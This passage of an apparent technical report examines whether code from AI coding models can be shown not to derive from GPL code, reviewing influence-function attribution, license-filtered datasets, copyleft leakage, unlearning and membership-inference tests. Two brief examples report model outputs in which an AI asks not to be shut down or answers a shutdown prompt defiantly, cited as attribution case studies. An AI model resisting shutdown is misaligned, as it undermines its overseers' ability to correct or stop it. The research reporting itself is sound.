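Liu and colleagues similarly warn users of their own tool not to read the documents it finds as causes of a model's answer, or even as support for it.

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on web text with copies of certain math problems inserted, then tested whether several tools could find each problem's copy. One tool, AirRep, which compares learned representations of texts, found the copy for 89.8% of the problems the model had memorized and 94.2% of those it hadn't. AirRep was finding identical text, whether or not that text had affected the model.

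Text can also affect a model without resembling its output. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) looked for the training text behind an answer in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top result was a passage from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. The passage shares few words with the answer, so a search for long exact matches would probably have missed it.

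### Leave-one-out retraining and influence functions

The direct way to measure a file's effect is leave-one-out retraining. The developer removes the file, trains the model again with everything else unchanged, and compares how likely each model is to produce the parser. This is Cohen's comparison applied to a single file. Testing every file in a billion-file dataset would take a billion training runs.

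Influence functions estimate the result from the model that already exists. In the version that Grosse and colleagues use, the effect of removing a training file z is

change in f ≈ (1/N) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The trained model's weights |
| N | The number of training files |
| z | The file to remove |
| f | The quantity of interest, here the model's loss on the parser, which rises as the parser becomes less likely |
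| ∇f(θ)ᵀ | The test gradient, which gives the rate at which f changes as each weight increases (ᵀ means that the numbers form a row) |
| L(z, θ) | The model's loss on file z |
| ∇L(z, θ) | The training gradient, which gives the same rates for the loss on z |
| H | The Hessian, a table that records, for every pair of weights, how the average training loss curves |
| H⁻¹ | The inverse of the Hessian |

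The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient shows the direction in which the file pulled each weight. The inverse Hessian converts this into how far the weights would move if the file were left out of training. They would move further in directions that hardly affect the loss on the rest of the data. The test gradient then converts the movement into a change in the loss on the parser. A positive result means the model would be less likely to write the parser without the file.

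We can check the estimate on a model with one weight. Suppose it trains on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and its loss on each number is half the squared distance from its weight. Training sets the weight to the average, 3. The Hessian is 1, and the training gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. If f is the weight itself, the test gradient is 1, and the formula predicts that removing the 6 changes the weight by −3/4. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives an average of 2, a change of −1. The estimate has the right sign but is a quarter too small, because the formula extrapolates from the effect of counting the 6 slightly less in the training loss to the effect of removing it completely.

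### Shortcuts from EK-FAC to STRIDE

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 52 billion weights would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables. One table records which inputs to the layer tend to be active together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, but each small table has only a million. A final correction adjusts the scale of the result to match measured gradients.

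This let them study models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. The largest models previously studied this way were image models with 300 million. But they analyzed only one type of layer, and they searched only a fraction of the training data because every candidate passage needs its own gradient.

*TRAK* (2023) introduced a method that compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of random combinations of its numbers, then averages the results over several trained models. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) introduced a method that doesn't use the Hessian.

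*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence function exactly. The method starts from the finished model and works backward through every step of training, adding up how each file's weight at that step affected the output. This takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and each new output needs another pass. A firm that wanted to trace six hundred lines of code separately would need six hundred passes.

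Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) use fewer backward passes in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. One pass can measure a weighted mixture of many outputs, so they choose a few informative mixtures and estimate the individual outputs from them.

Dagli and colleagues' method, STRIDE, traces an output to training data without changing the model's weights. It learns small adjustments to the model's internal signals that imitate the effect of training on different, overlapping subsets of the data. It then measures how each adjustment changes the output in question and looks for a small set of training examples that explains the pattern of changes.

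### Checking scores by retraining

Researchers usually check an attribution method by retraining on subsets, because removing files one at a time would take too many runs. They remove a random part of the training data, train a new model on the rest, and record its loss on a given output, then repeat this with many subsets. For each subset, they also predict the change in loss by adding up the method's scores for the removed files. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. It is 1 if the method ranks the retrained models perfectly and about 0 if it does no better than guessing.

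| Method | Model | Training stage | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | ResNet-9, an image classifier | Main training | 0.96 |
| TRAK and EK-FAC | ResNet-9 | Main training | about 0.25 at best |
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion weights | Fine-tuning | 0.97 |
| TRAK and EK-FAC | Gemma-2B | Fine-tuning | about 0 |
| Exact influence, one pass per output | Language model with 92 million weights | Fine-tuning | 0.995 |
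| Chen and colleagues, 50 or 100 passes for 500 outputs | The same | Fine-tuning | 0.39 or 0.55 |
| STRIDE | Language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights | Pretraining | 0.16 to 0.18 |

Every row except the last comes from tests that removed 1% of the data. Pretraining is the long first stage of training on a huge collection of text, and fine-tuning is a shorter stage on selected data. Most of the GPL code in a model's training data probably enters during pretraining, so the last row comes closest to the firm's problem. The correlations in that row are low, although STRIDE beat every other method that Dagli and colleagues tested on pretraining. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ranks.

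Influence estimates for larger models are usually not checked by retraining the model without the passage. Grosse and colleagues instead compared their EK-FAC estimates with the result of adjusting a trained model slightly toward a passage while penalizing other changes. The agreement shows that EK-FAC approximates this adjustment well, but Grosse and colleagues don't address how well the adjustment represents training without the passage. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports recent findings that influence estimates can match the effects of changing a language model's training data only weakly.

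Even a striking result is hard to judge without retraining. In one example, Dagli and colleagues gave an OLMo model with 7 billion weights the beginning of a sentence about people trying to shut it down, and the model completed it with defiant text. STRIDE ranked advice for federal contractors during a US government shutdown as the most influential training text. The word "shutdown" may really have linked that advice to the model's output, or STRIDE may have been wrong.

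Retraining takes a lot of computation, even for research models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, reports that checking its attributions this way took about 5,700 hours of graphics-processor time.

### Fifty copies of one function

Suppose fifty projects contain the same GPL function, and a developer trains on all of them. Assume, for illustration, that each copy closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the model's probability of reproducing the function and certainty. After k copies the probability is

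P(k) = 1 − 0.8ᵏ.

| Copies left in the training data | Probability of reproducing the function |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.99999 |
| 49 | 0.99998 |
| 25 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.893 |
| 5 | 0.672 |
| 1 | 0.200 |
| 0 | 0 |

Removing one of the fifty copies lowers the probability by 0.8⁴⁹ − 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.0000036. This is each copy's leave-one-out score, and the fifty scores add up to about 0.00018. But removing all fifty copies lowers the probability from almost 1 to 0. The developer could truthfully tell each of the fifty project owners that their copy made almost no difference, even though the model learned the function only from those copies.

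These scores would be wrong for the firm's purpose even if the developer had calculated them exactly by retraining the model. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one copy while the other forty-nine remain, but the firm needs to know the effect of removing all fifty. LiCoEval shows that duplication on this scale is common, as half of its functions appear in at least 54 projects.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed a related failure. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on documents describing invented functions, each of which always returned one fixed value. The model could have learned these functions only from those documents, so the researchers knew which ones an attribution method should find. With one document per function, the TRAK method found the right document about 90% of the time. With fifty, it found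 fewer than 10% of them, and the recall of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. The fifty documents described the same function in different words, so the experiment didn't test exact copies.

They trace part of the failure to the gradients. The standard training loss multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model predicts each token of a memorized function with a probability of 0.999, this factor is 0.001, so a thoroughly memorized file can have a tiny gradient and a low score. Most of a document's tokens also have nothing to do with the output, so averaging over the document hides the few that do.

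Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with one whose gradient lacks this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. These changes raised average recall across six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one test with fifty documents per function, a simple comparison of gradients improved from 1% to 100%. A developer could use such a method to find the copies of a GPL function. But the experiment covered only single-token answers, and a list of the right files doesn't show how much they contributed together.

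The usual retraining check won't expose the problem either. If researchers remove a random 1% of the data, the chance that all fifty copies are in that 1% is 0.01⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 subsets that each keep half of the data, but the chance that a given subset excludes all fifty copies is still about one in a quadrillion. A method could therefore get a perfect score on this check without having to predict what happens when every copy of the function is removed.

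### Scoring copies as a group

The obvious remedy is to score all fifty copies together. Adding up their individual scores doesn't work, as the example shows. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that these sums tend to underestimate the effect of removing a group and overestimate the effect of adding one.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for how the files in a group interact:

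change in f ≈ (1/N) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ · u + (1/2N²) · uᵀ · H_f · u.

Here u is the sum of H⁻¹∇L(z, θ) over all the files in the group, and H_f measures how f curves as the weights change. The first term is the usual sum of individual scores. For fifty identical copies, the first term is 50 times its value for one copy, and the second is 2,500 times its value for one copy because it contains an entry for every pairing. For a known group, the second term takes little extra computation because the method can add up the files' effects before multiplying.

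Heo and colleagues tested this by retraining small models, the largest a ResNet-9, without groups of similar examples. On the harder tests, the usual sum had almost no correlation with the actual effects, and adding the new term raised the correlation by up to 0.67. They also used the method to choose training data for a language model with 8 billion weights, but they didn't retrain that model to check the method's group scores.

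The correction still extrapolates from the fully trained model, which is a poor starting point when there are fifty copies. In the invented example, a second-order estimate at fifty copies predicts that removing them all lowers the probability by about 0.001. That is better than 0.00018, but the true drop is almost 1. The curve is nearly flat at fifty copies, so its slope and curvature there are little help in predicting the steep part below ten. Dagli and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for STRIDE, which assumes that individual influences add up. They say this assumption may fail for some kinds of memorization.

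Someone also has to decide which files belong to the group. Exact copies are easy to find, but the model may have learned the same design from a translated or reorganized version of the function, and similarity tools miss many of these. Checking every possible group is infeasible, because even fifty files form more than a quadrillion groups.

Retraining without the group avoids extrapolation but requires one training run per group. A developer who wanted to test 10,000 GPL projects separately would need 10,000 runs. The firm's condition covers all GPL code at once, so a single run without any of it would be enough. But the developer could then simply let the firm use that second model.

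### Many small influences

A parser may also depend on many different GPL files that each contributed very little. Suppose the training data contains 10 million such files, and each raises the natural logarithm of the parser's probability by 0.0000001. No current method could distinguish an effect that small from zero. Together, though, the files raise the logarithm by 1, which makes the parser about 2.7 times as likely.

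Grosse and colleagues found that a few passages influenced language models much more than the rest, but the total influence was spread over many passages. Dagli and colleagues report that influence concentrates on a small fraction of the training examples. Both can be true, because a small fraction of a huge dataset is still a large number of examples.

STRIDE's calculation assumes that only a few training examples matter for a given output. In its largest setting, the mathematical argument for the method assumes around 50 out of about 11.4 million. The method then favors solutions in which most scores are exactly zero, so a GPL file can get a score of zero even if it had a small effect.

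### Scores that depend on the training run

Two training runs on the same data produce different models, because the weights start at random values and the files arrive in a random order. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that most attribution methods predict only how a newly trained model would behave on average. Some of the difference between that prediction and a particular model's behavior comes from chance, which no score for the data can account for.

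The firm has one parser, produced by one model. To study that particular model, Ilyas and Engstrom keep everything except the training data fixed, including the starting weights and the order of the files. Their method, MAGIC, achieves near-perfect correlations in this setting, but the correlations weaken as researchers remove more data. MAGIC also works only if small changes to the data have small, regular effects on training, and developers may have to change their usual training procedure to meet that condition.

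### Who can run these methods?

OLMoTrace needs the complete training data but not the model's weights. EK-FAC and TRAK need both. MAGIC also needs a way to retrace the training run step by step. For most commercial coding models, only the developer has any of these, so the lawyer can't calculate a score or check one that the developer provides. Outsiders can try membership inference on some models, but it tests whether a file was in the training data, not how the file affected the output.

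A developer that publishes a low score also chooses the method, the way of grouping files, and the quantity to measure, and each choice may change the result. The firm would at least need to know these choices and see how well the method predicted the results of retraining on similar code. Grosse and colleagues included a programming question about binary search among their examples, but that is far from a test on a six-hundred-line parser.

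### What score would mean "not derived from"?

There is no agreed score below which an output counts as independent of a training file. A threshold of zero would be too strict, because almost every training file shifts the weights slightly and so affects almost every output. By that standard, a model with any GPL file in its training data would break the firm's condition with almost every line it wrote, even in a program as simple as FizzBuzz.

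A small positive limit would need scores with a meaningful scale, and many methods don't produce them. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC before plotting them next to the true losses, because the predictions weren't of the right order of magnitude. Such scores can rank files but can't measure how much any of them mattered. A limit based on rank doesn't work either, because some file always comes first, even if the model trained only on MIT-licensed code and wrote something entirely new.

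Scores can also be negative. A GPL parser with an unusual design might make the model less likely to write the ordinary version that the firm received, so removing that parser from the training data would make the firm's code more likely. The GPL parser would then have influenced the result, but few people would say that the firm's code derives from it.

The fifty copies would all pass any limit on individual files. A strict limit on the highest scores also misses some clear cases. In the experiment with inserted math problems, Dagli and colleagues counted a copy as found if its score was among the most extreme. An established gradient method called LoGra found 62.1% of the copies, and adding STRIDE raised this to 74.2%. Even then, the combined method missed about a quarter of the copies, which the researchers had inserted themselves.

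Researchers don't need such a limit, because they test whether a method ranks files correctly or predicts the effects of removing them. Yu and colleagues advise caution in applying current methods to copyright, since scores for whole documents can be unreliable when only a few tokens matter.

A limit on the combined effect of all GPL code would fit the firm's condition better. If the model would almost never write the checksum routine without GPL code in its training data, nearly everyone would agree that the routine came from GPL code, but if GPL code makes the parser 2.7 times as likely, the parser's origin is much less clear. Mathematical definitions of copying can express such a limit, but someone has to choose the number, and neither the GPL nor the jury instructions on copying specify one.

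## Does training only on permitted code solve the problem?

A developer who can't measure how much GPL code influenced an output can instead train the model without GPL code. If nothing in the training data stems from GPL code, training exclusion and counterfactual independence both hold, and nobody has to estimate influence. But the developer first has to separate the GPL code from hundreds of millions of other files. People can't read that many, so the promise depends on how accurately software can distinguish licenses.

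### How BigCode built The Stack v2

The Stack is the best-known license-filtered collection of code. It comes from BigCode, an open research project led by the companies ServiceNow and Hugging Face. The first version included only repositories with a clear permissive license file in their top folder, according to *MixtureVitae* (2025). *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the second version and the models trained on it, which have 3, 7 and 15 billion weights.

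The researchers started from the archive of Software Heritage, a nonprofit that preserves source code, and took the latest main version of each GitHub repository. GitHub's records listed a license for only about 3% of these repositories. In the rest, the researchers searched by name for files likely to contain or refer to a license, such as LICENSE or README. They ran the scanner ScanCode on those files and applied any license it found to everything in the same folder and its subfolders.

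The Stack v2 includes code under permissive licenses and excludes code under commercial ones. Its developers also left out copyleft code, partly because there was relatively little of it and partly because they weren't sure how the programmers who wrote it felt about AI training. But they kept files with no detected license, which the first version had excluded. Such code is still under copyright, so The Stack v2 is not strictly a collection of permitted code. This also affects the firm, because a GPL file that has lost its notice looks the same as a file that never had a license.

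The researchers next removed near-duplicates. They compared files by their overlapping runs of five tokens and grouped files that shared about 70% of these runs. They kept one file from each group, preferably from the repository with the most stars and forks. This makes memorization less likely, but the most popular copy isn't necessarily the original and may carry the wrong license.

Developers could look up their repositories in an online tool and ask BigCode to leave them out. By the deadline of 20 November 2023, 91 users and organizations had done so, and BigCode removed 22,066 of their files. Copies of the same code in other people's repositories could remain.

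The largest model's training set contained more than 900 billion tokens, including about 775 billion tokens of code in 619 languages. Much of the rest was text about programming, such as Stack Overflow answers and documentation from websites. Two of those websites belong to Linux and GCC, both GPL projects. Even if the filter had caught every GPL source file, the models would still have learned from these projects' documentation and any example code in it.

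### The Common Pile's stricter rules

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text and code from 30 sources. They accepted works in the public domain and works under licenses that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. They dropped whole sources if they doubted that the copyright holder had chosen the stated license. They searched web pages for Creative Commons markers, but a page can carry a marker that covers only one photo, so they then checked the 1,000 largest websites by hand and kept only those that had licensed all their content.

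For the code, they instead took the openly licensed part of The Stack v2 and relied on BigCode's license detection. This excludes files without a license, but any file that BigCode mislabeled as permissive could still get through. Quality filters then reduced the code from 4,775 gigabytes to 260.

The rules also admit CC BY-SA, a copyleft license for text and other creative works. It covers the Stack Exchange sites, where programmers post code in their answers. These sites make up about 13% of the training mixture, roughly the same share as The Stack v2, for Comma, the pair of models that Kandpal and colleagues trained. That may be acceptable to a firm that objects only to the GPL, but not to one that wants no copyleft material at all. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a Dutch dataset, excludes such text on the assumption that a model is a derivative work of its training data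 and would have to carry the same license.

### What the filter costs in ability

HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python problems. The table shows the percentage that each model solved, either in one attempt or in at least one of ten attempts. The two groups of results come from different test setups, so only results with the same number of attempts are comparable.

| Model | Attempts | HumanEval | MBPP |
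|---|---|---|---|
| **StarCoder2-15B** | 1 | 46.3 | 66.2 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 1 | 37.8 | 62.4 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 1 | 48.2 | 65.4 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 1 | 54.3 | 73.2 |
| **Comma, 1 trillion tokens** | 10 | 36.5 | 35.5 |
| Llama 1 7B | 10 | 19.9 | 27.9 |
| MPT-7B | 10 | 27.3 | 33.2 |
| **Comma, 2 trillion tokens** | 10 | 44.2 | 41.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 26.1 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeekLLM 7B | 10 | 43.1 | 43.8 |
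| Qwen3 8B | 10 | 94.5 | 67.5 |

The models in bold had license-filtered training data. StarCoder2-15B beat CodeLlama-13B and roughly matched a model more than twice its size. The developers of CodeLlama and DeepSeekCoder haven't disclosed their training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. The Comma comparison is cleaner, because every model except Qwen3 has about 7 billion weights and trained on the same number of tokens as the Comma model above it. Among these matched models, the filter seems to reduce coding ability only slightly, though Comma did worse on some tests of everyday common sense.

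Training budgets are no longer equal, though. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, and there is too little openly licensed text to match that. Kandpal and colleagues had already repeated some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens. The tests also cover only single functions, and the results give no evidence that Comma or StarCoder2 could write the firm's six-hundred-line parser.

### Newer datasets still use The Stack

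Later datasets have not replaced The Stack as a source of code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of coding models, calls The Stack v2 the current industry standard. *MixtureVitae* presents a training set built mainly from permissively licensed text, with 26.6 billion tokens taken from the first version of The Stack. It acknowledges that the repository filter offers no guarantee for individual files, but argues that an open, capable and legally cautious coding model would be nearly impossible without this code.

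*The German Commons* (Gienapp and Schlatt, 2025) contains 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, not code. The Dutch corpus is the most restrictive about code, with only four common open-source licenses allowed. A shorter list makes the terms easier to follow, but it doesn't help if someone has put one of those licenses on a GPL file.

### Copyleft code in permissive datasets

In *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements in Large Language Model Training* (2024), Katzy, Popescu and colleagues at Delft University of Technology measured how much copyleft code ends up in training datasets. They identified 53 language models trained on whole code files and found six of their training datasets openly available. They also collected 35 million copyleft files by downloading up to 10,000 GitHub repositories under the GPL or AGPL for each of 32 programming languages.

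Two checks tested the training datasets for copyleft code. The first hashed every file and looked for exact matches in the copyleft collection. The second searched the comment at the top of each file for a GPL or AGPL notice.

| Dataset | Files | Exact copy in the copyleft collection | GPL or AGPL notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Stack v1** | 262.7 million | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| **RedPajama** | 28.8 million | 5.5% | 0.05% |
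| The Pile | 18.0 million | 22.8% | 4.6% |
| CodeParrot | 18.7 million | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| GitHub-Code | 115.1 million | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| CodeClippy | 71.1 million | 11.2% | 4.0% |

Only two of the six datasets were said to contain just permissively licensed code. Across all six, 38 million of 514 million files had an exact copy in a collection of copyleft-licensed code.

The 38 million matching files aren't necessarily under the GPL. If a GPL project includes an MIT-licensed library, the library's files appear in both collections, and training on them breaks no rule. Katzy and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't show which license applies. GitHub-Code had the lowest share of matches even though it had no license filter, so the share of matches is a poor measure of how well a filter works.

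The notices are better evidence. More than two million files in The Stack v1 had a GPL or AGPL notice in their first comment. Some may offer a choice between the GPL and a permissive license, but probably not all of them do. The filters clearly helped, since the two filtered datasets had a much smaller share of notices than the other four. But training exclusion fails if even one GPL file is left.

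The hash check also misses any copy with even a small change, such as different indentation. In *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code*, Popescu (2025) later compared copyleft Java code with The Stack v2 and found near-duplicates as well as exact copies. He considers near-duplicates a legal gray area.

### How a GPL file gets the wrong license

These errors arise because programmers copy files from one repository to another, and the license doesn't always go with them. Suppose a programmer copies the GPL parser into a subfolder of her own project, which has an MIT license in its top folder. The first version of The Stack would have accepted the whole repository. The second version's scan would also label the parser MIT, unless the subfolder had its own license file. The parser may still begin with a GPL notice, but the scan reads only files with names like LICENSE or README.

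Another programmer deletes the notice and uploads the parser to a repository with no license. The first version of The Stack would have excluded this repository, but the second would include it. Removing duplicates doesn't help either. If the filter has already discarded the correctly labeled copies, only the wrongly labeled one is left, and the developer keeps it.

Even a very accurate filter would let some GPL code through. The largest StarCoder2 model trained on about 528 million files from 32 popular languages alone. If the filter had wrongly admitted one in every million of those files, the model would have trained on about 528 files that should have been excluded.

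Katzy and colleagues advise developers to search a dataset for licensing problems before training on it. A developer could read the first comment of every source file and remove any file that also appears in a large copyleft collection. For The Stack v1, removing those matches would have cut about 6% of the files, including some that were permissively licensed. A firm that cares more about excluding unpermitted code than about coding ability might accept that loss.

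### Equivalent code with different wording

Searches for matching text can't find code that someone has rewritten. The best measure of how common rewritten material is in training data comes from research on benchmarks. Developers try to keep benchmark questions out of their training data, usually by deleting documents that share a run of words with a question. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 for questions that remained in reworded form.

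Researchers used embeddings to compare coding test problems with 1% of a model's main training data and all of the data from its later training stages. For each problem, they took the 100 closest training texts and had a language model judge whether any was equivalent. They found an equivalent for 77.5% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP. When they checked only the closest text for each CodeForces problem, the figure was 28.4%, so a wider search would probably find more.

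The model also learned from the rewritten versions. Before extra training, Olmo 3 solved 46.4% of the MBPP problems. After training on exact copies of half the problems, it solved 63.0% of that half. Training on rewritten versions raised the score to 55.1%, a gain about half as large. However, the MBPP results vary by several points for no clear reason.

The study is about exercises, not licensed code, but a license filter has the same problem. A Rust translation of the GPL parser may share no long run of text with the original, yet a model could still learn the original's design from it. Such code can get into a permissive dataset. Chardet's new version, for example, has a permissive license, so a filter would accept it, along with the details that Claude's subagents took from the old LGPL code.

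Filtering by meaning would remove too much. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that equivalent texts can arise independently. Every parser for the firm's format does much the same thing, so a filter that removed everything equivalent to the GPL parser would also remove parsers by people who had never seen it. To remove only what derives from the GPL parser, the developer would need to know each program's history, which often isn't clear from its text.

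### Permissive licenses require a notice

Even if a filter perfectly limits training to permissively licensed code, the firm must still meet the conditions of those licenses. The Apache 2.0 and BSD 3-Clause licenses, like the MIT license, require notices, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). A model may have learned the code without those notices. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which uses The Stack v2 for training, lists compliance with the original licenses, including attribution, among the dataset's terms.

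In LiCoEval, StarCoder2-15B copied only permissively licensed functions, as one would hope after its training data was filtered by license, but it usually failed to name the right license. BigCode put the repository's name before the code in about half of the training examples, but that order doesn't train a model to name the repository from the code.

A shortage of permitted code may make this problem worse, because developers repeat the same code more often in training, and repetition increases memorization. Kandpal and colleagues note that crediting authors is relatively easy when sharing a dataset, but that tracing a model's output to its sources remains a research problem.

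Using an open model helps the firm here, though, because BigCode lets anyone search the training data, as it did for the first StarCoder. The firm could check its parser for code copied directly from that data and add any missing notices.

### Synthetic data

Many developers now train models partly on text that other models have written. Suppose a large model has memorized the GPL parser's checksum routine. A developer asks it for a million programming exercises with solutions and publishes them under the MIT license. One of the solutions contains the routine. A smaller model trains on the exercises and learns the routine, although none of its training files came from a GPL project or carried a GPL notice.

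Kandpal and colleagues left out text written by language models for a related reason. People have released such datasets under open licenses, but it is unclear whether they may do so if the model was trained on unlicensed work. *MixtureVitae* is less strict and contains a large synthetic subset, according to *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), which compares training datasets.

Synthetic code is hard to avoid entirely because people also publish code they wrote with an assistant. If the assistant learned from GPL code and the programmer chooses an MIT license, the filter detects only the MIT license. Kandpal and colleagues assembled their dataset in late 2024, and one assembled today would probably contain much more such code.

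The later stages of training need the same checks. StarCoder2's developers released it as a base model, which completes text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions. A company that turns it into an assistant might fine-tune it on answers from a larger model and bring back what BigCode filtered out. Checks can also fail at these stages. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the data for Olmo 3's final training stage contained exact copies of about half the puzzles in a test that its developers used to evaluate the model.

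### A clean model with a search tool

A model trained without GPL code can still read it during a session. If the model searches the web for the file format and finds the GPL parser, the training filter makes no difference, so the firm still needs isolation and a complete log. If the firm has a stronger model write the specification for a weaker, license-filtered one, the stronger model could also pass on details it learned from the GPL parser.

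### Can a developer remove GPL code after training?

If a developer discovers after training that thousands of GPL files were included by mistake, or an author asks for removal after the deadline, the developer can delete the files from the dataset, but the model has already learned from them. Retraining is expensive. The 7-billion-parameter version of StarCoder2, which is small by current standards, took 145,152 GPU hours to train.

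Unlearning adjusts the weights of the existing model, which takes less computation than training a new one. One method resumes training on the unwanted files but reverses the weight updates, so the model becomes less likely to produce their text. Another looks for the parts of the network that matter most for the unwanted text and edits them. Katzy and colleagues warned in 2024 that nobody had shown removal from the weights to be foolproof.

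It is also hard to tell whether the model has lost the GPL parser or has only become less likely to write it in response to the prompts the developer tried. Another prompt or further training might still bring it out. A serious test would train the model briefly on other parsers and check whether it relearns the GPL parser faster than a model that never saw it. Cohen's comparison with a model trained on the scrubbed data would test this directly, but unlearning was supposed to make training that second model unnecessary.

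The developer also needs a list of what to remove. If the list contains only files labeled GPL, it omits the copy of the parser in the MIT project, the copy without a notice and the Rust translation. The model could still write the parser from what it learned from those versions. A developer with a complete list could have filtered the data before training.

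## Can an outsider check what a model was trained on?

Suppose a developer tells the firm that it filtered all GPL code out of its model's training data. The firm usually can't see that data, so it can't repeat the filtering. It can still test the model, and it can run some of these tests without the developer's help.

### Membership inference

Training adjusts a model's weights to predict the training files better, so a model tends to predict a file it was trained on better than a similar file it wasn't. Membership inference uses this difference to guess whether a given file was in the training data. The simplest test averages the surprisal of all the tokens in the file, where a token's surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6.

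The tester also needs a cutoff. Say she collects 1,000 files that the model can't have seen, and only one averages below 0.4. A cutoff of 0.4 then gives a false-positive rate (the share of unseen files wrongly flagged) of about 0.1%. If the GPL parser averages 0.3, the test flags it. A lower cutoff would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the files that were in the training data.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should judge membership inference tests by how many training files they find at false-positive rates of 0.1% or less. Most earlier tests did poorly by that standard, because a test can be right fairly often without reliably classifying any single file. The strongest tests also compare the model with others that the tester has trained. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*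 (2026) points out that an auditor with a single deployed model can't do this.

### The Poisoned Chalice competition

A 2026 competition tested how well membership inference works on source code. The organizers needed models whose training data is public (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026, *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*). Entrants developed their methods on the StarCoder2 models with 3 and 7 billion weights. The organizers held back another code model, Mellum, to see whether the methods worked on a model the entrants hadn't practiced on.

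The files the models were trained on came from a subset of The Stack v2. The unseen files came from The Heap, which contains no exact or near copies of anything in The Stack v2. Both groups covered Go, Java, Python, Ruby and Rust. A method could still have told the groups apart by vocabulary or dates, so the organizers trained a simple classifier on the words in each file and kept only the files it misclassified.

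The organizers ranked the methods by AUC, the probability that a method gives a random training file a higher score than a random unseen one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. The winner, SERSEM, scored 0.773 on StarCoder2-3B and 0.753 on Mellum. The only other entry and the organizers' three baselines scored between 0.563 and 0.597 on StarCoder2-3B, and between 0.568 and 0.613 on Mellum.

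SERSEM relies little on predictable syntax and more on traces of individual programmers, such as comments, long names, odd formatting and TODO notes. It also uses signals from inside the network, so the tester needs the model's weights, which a firm that uses a model over the internet doesn't have.

An AUC of 0.773 is far from proof that a model was trained on a particular file. If the scores of seen and unseen files follow bell curves of equal width, a method with this AUC would find only about 2% of the training files at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would probably miss the GPL parser even if the parser was in the training data. Researchers don't agree on an acceptable false-positive rate, so the organizers didn't choose one.

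### From single files to whole datasets

A weak test is more useful when run on many files. If the firm tests 10,000 GPL files at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it should expect about 10 flags if the model saw none of them and about 200 if the model saw them all. That difference is easy to notice, although the firm still couldn't be sure whether the model saw any particular file.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDeC, a test designed for whole datasets, such as a GPL project with several hundred files. The tester measures how well the model predicts one file, then places another file from the project before it in the prompt and measures again. If the project is new to the model, the extra file usually helps because it reveals the project's names and conventions. A model trained on the project has little left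 to learn from the extra file, which may even disturb its recall. The CoDeC score is the share of files that the model predicts worse with the extra file.

Across 13 models with public training data, CoDeC separated datasets the models had trained on from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%. It needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights, and 100 examples are enough for a stable score.

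CoDeC's 99.9% isn't comparable with SERSEM's 0.773, because CoDeC scores whole datasets and was tested on an easier task. The unseen datasets all appeared after the models' training data ended, so they also differed from the training data in other ways. Average surprise, the simplest method, reached 75.7% on the same test but only 59.4% on StarCoder2-3B in the competition.

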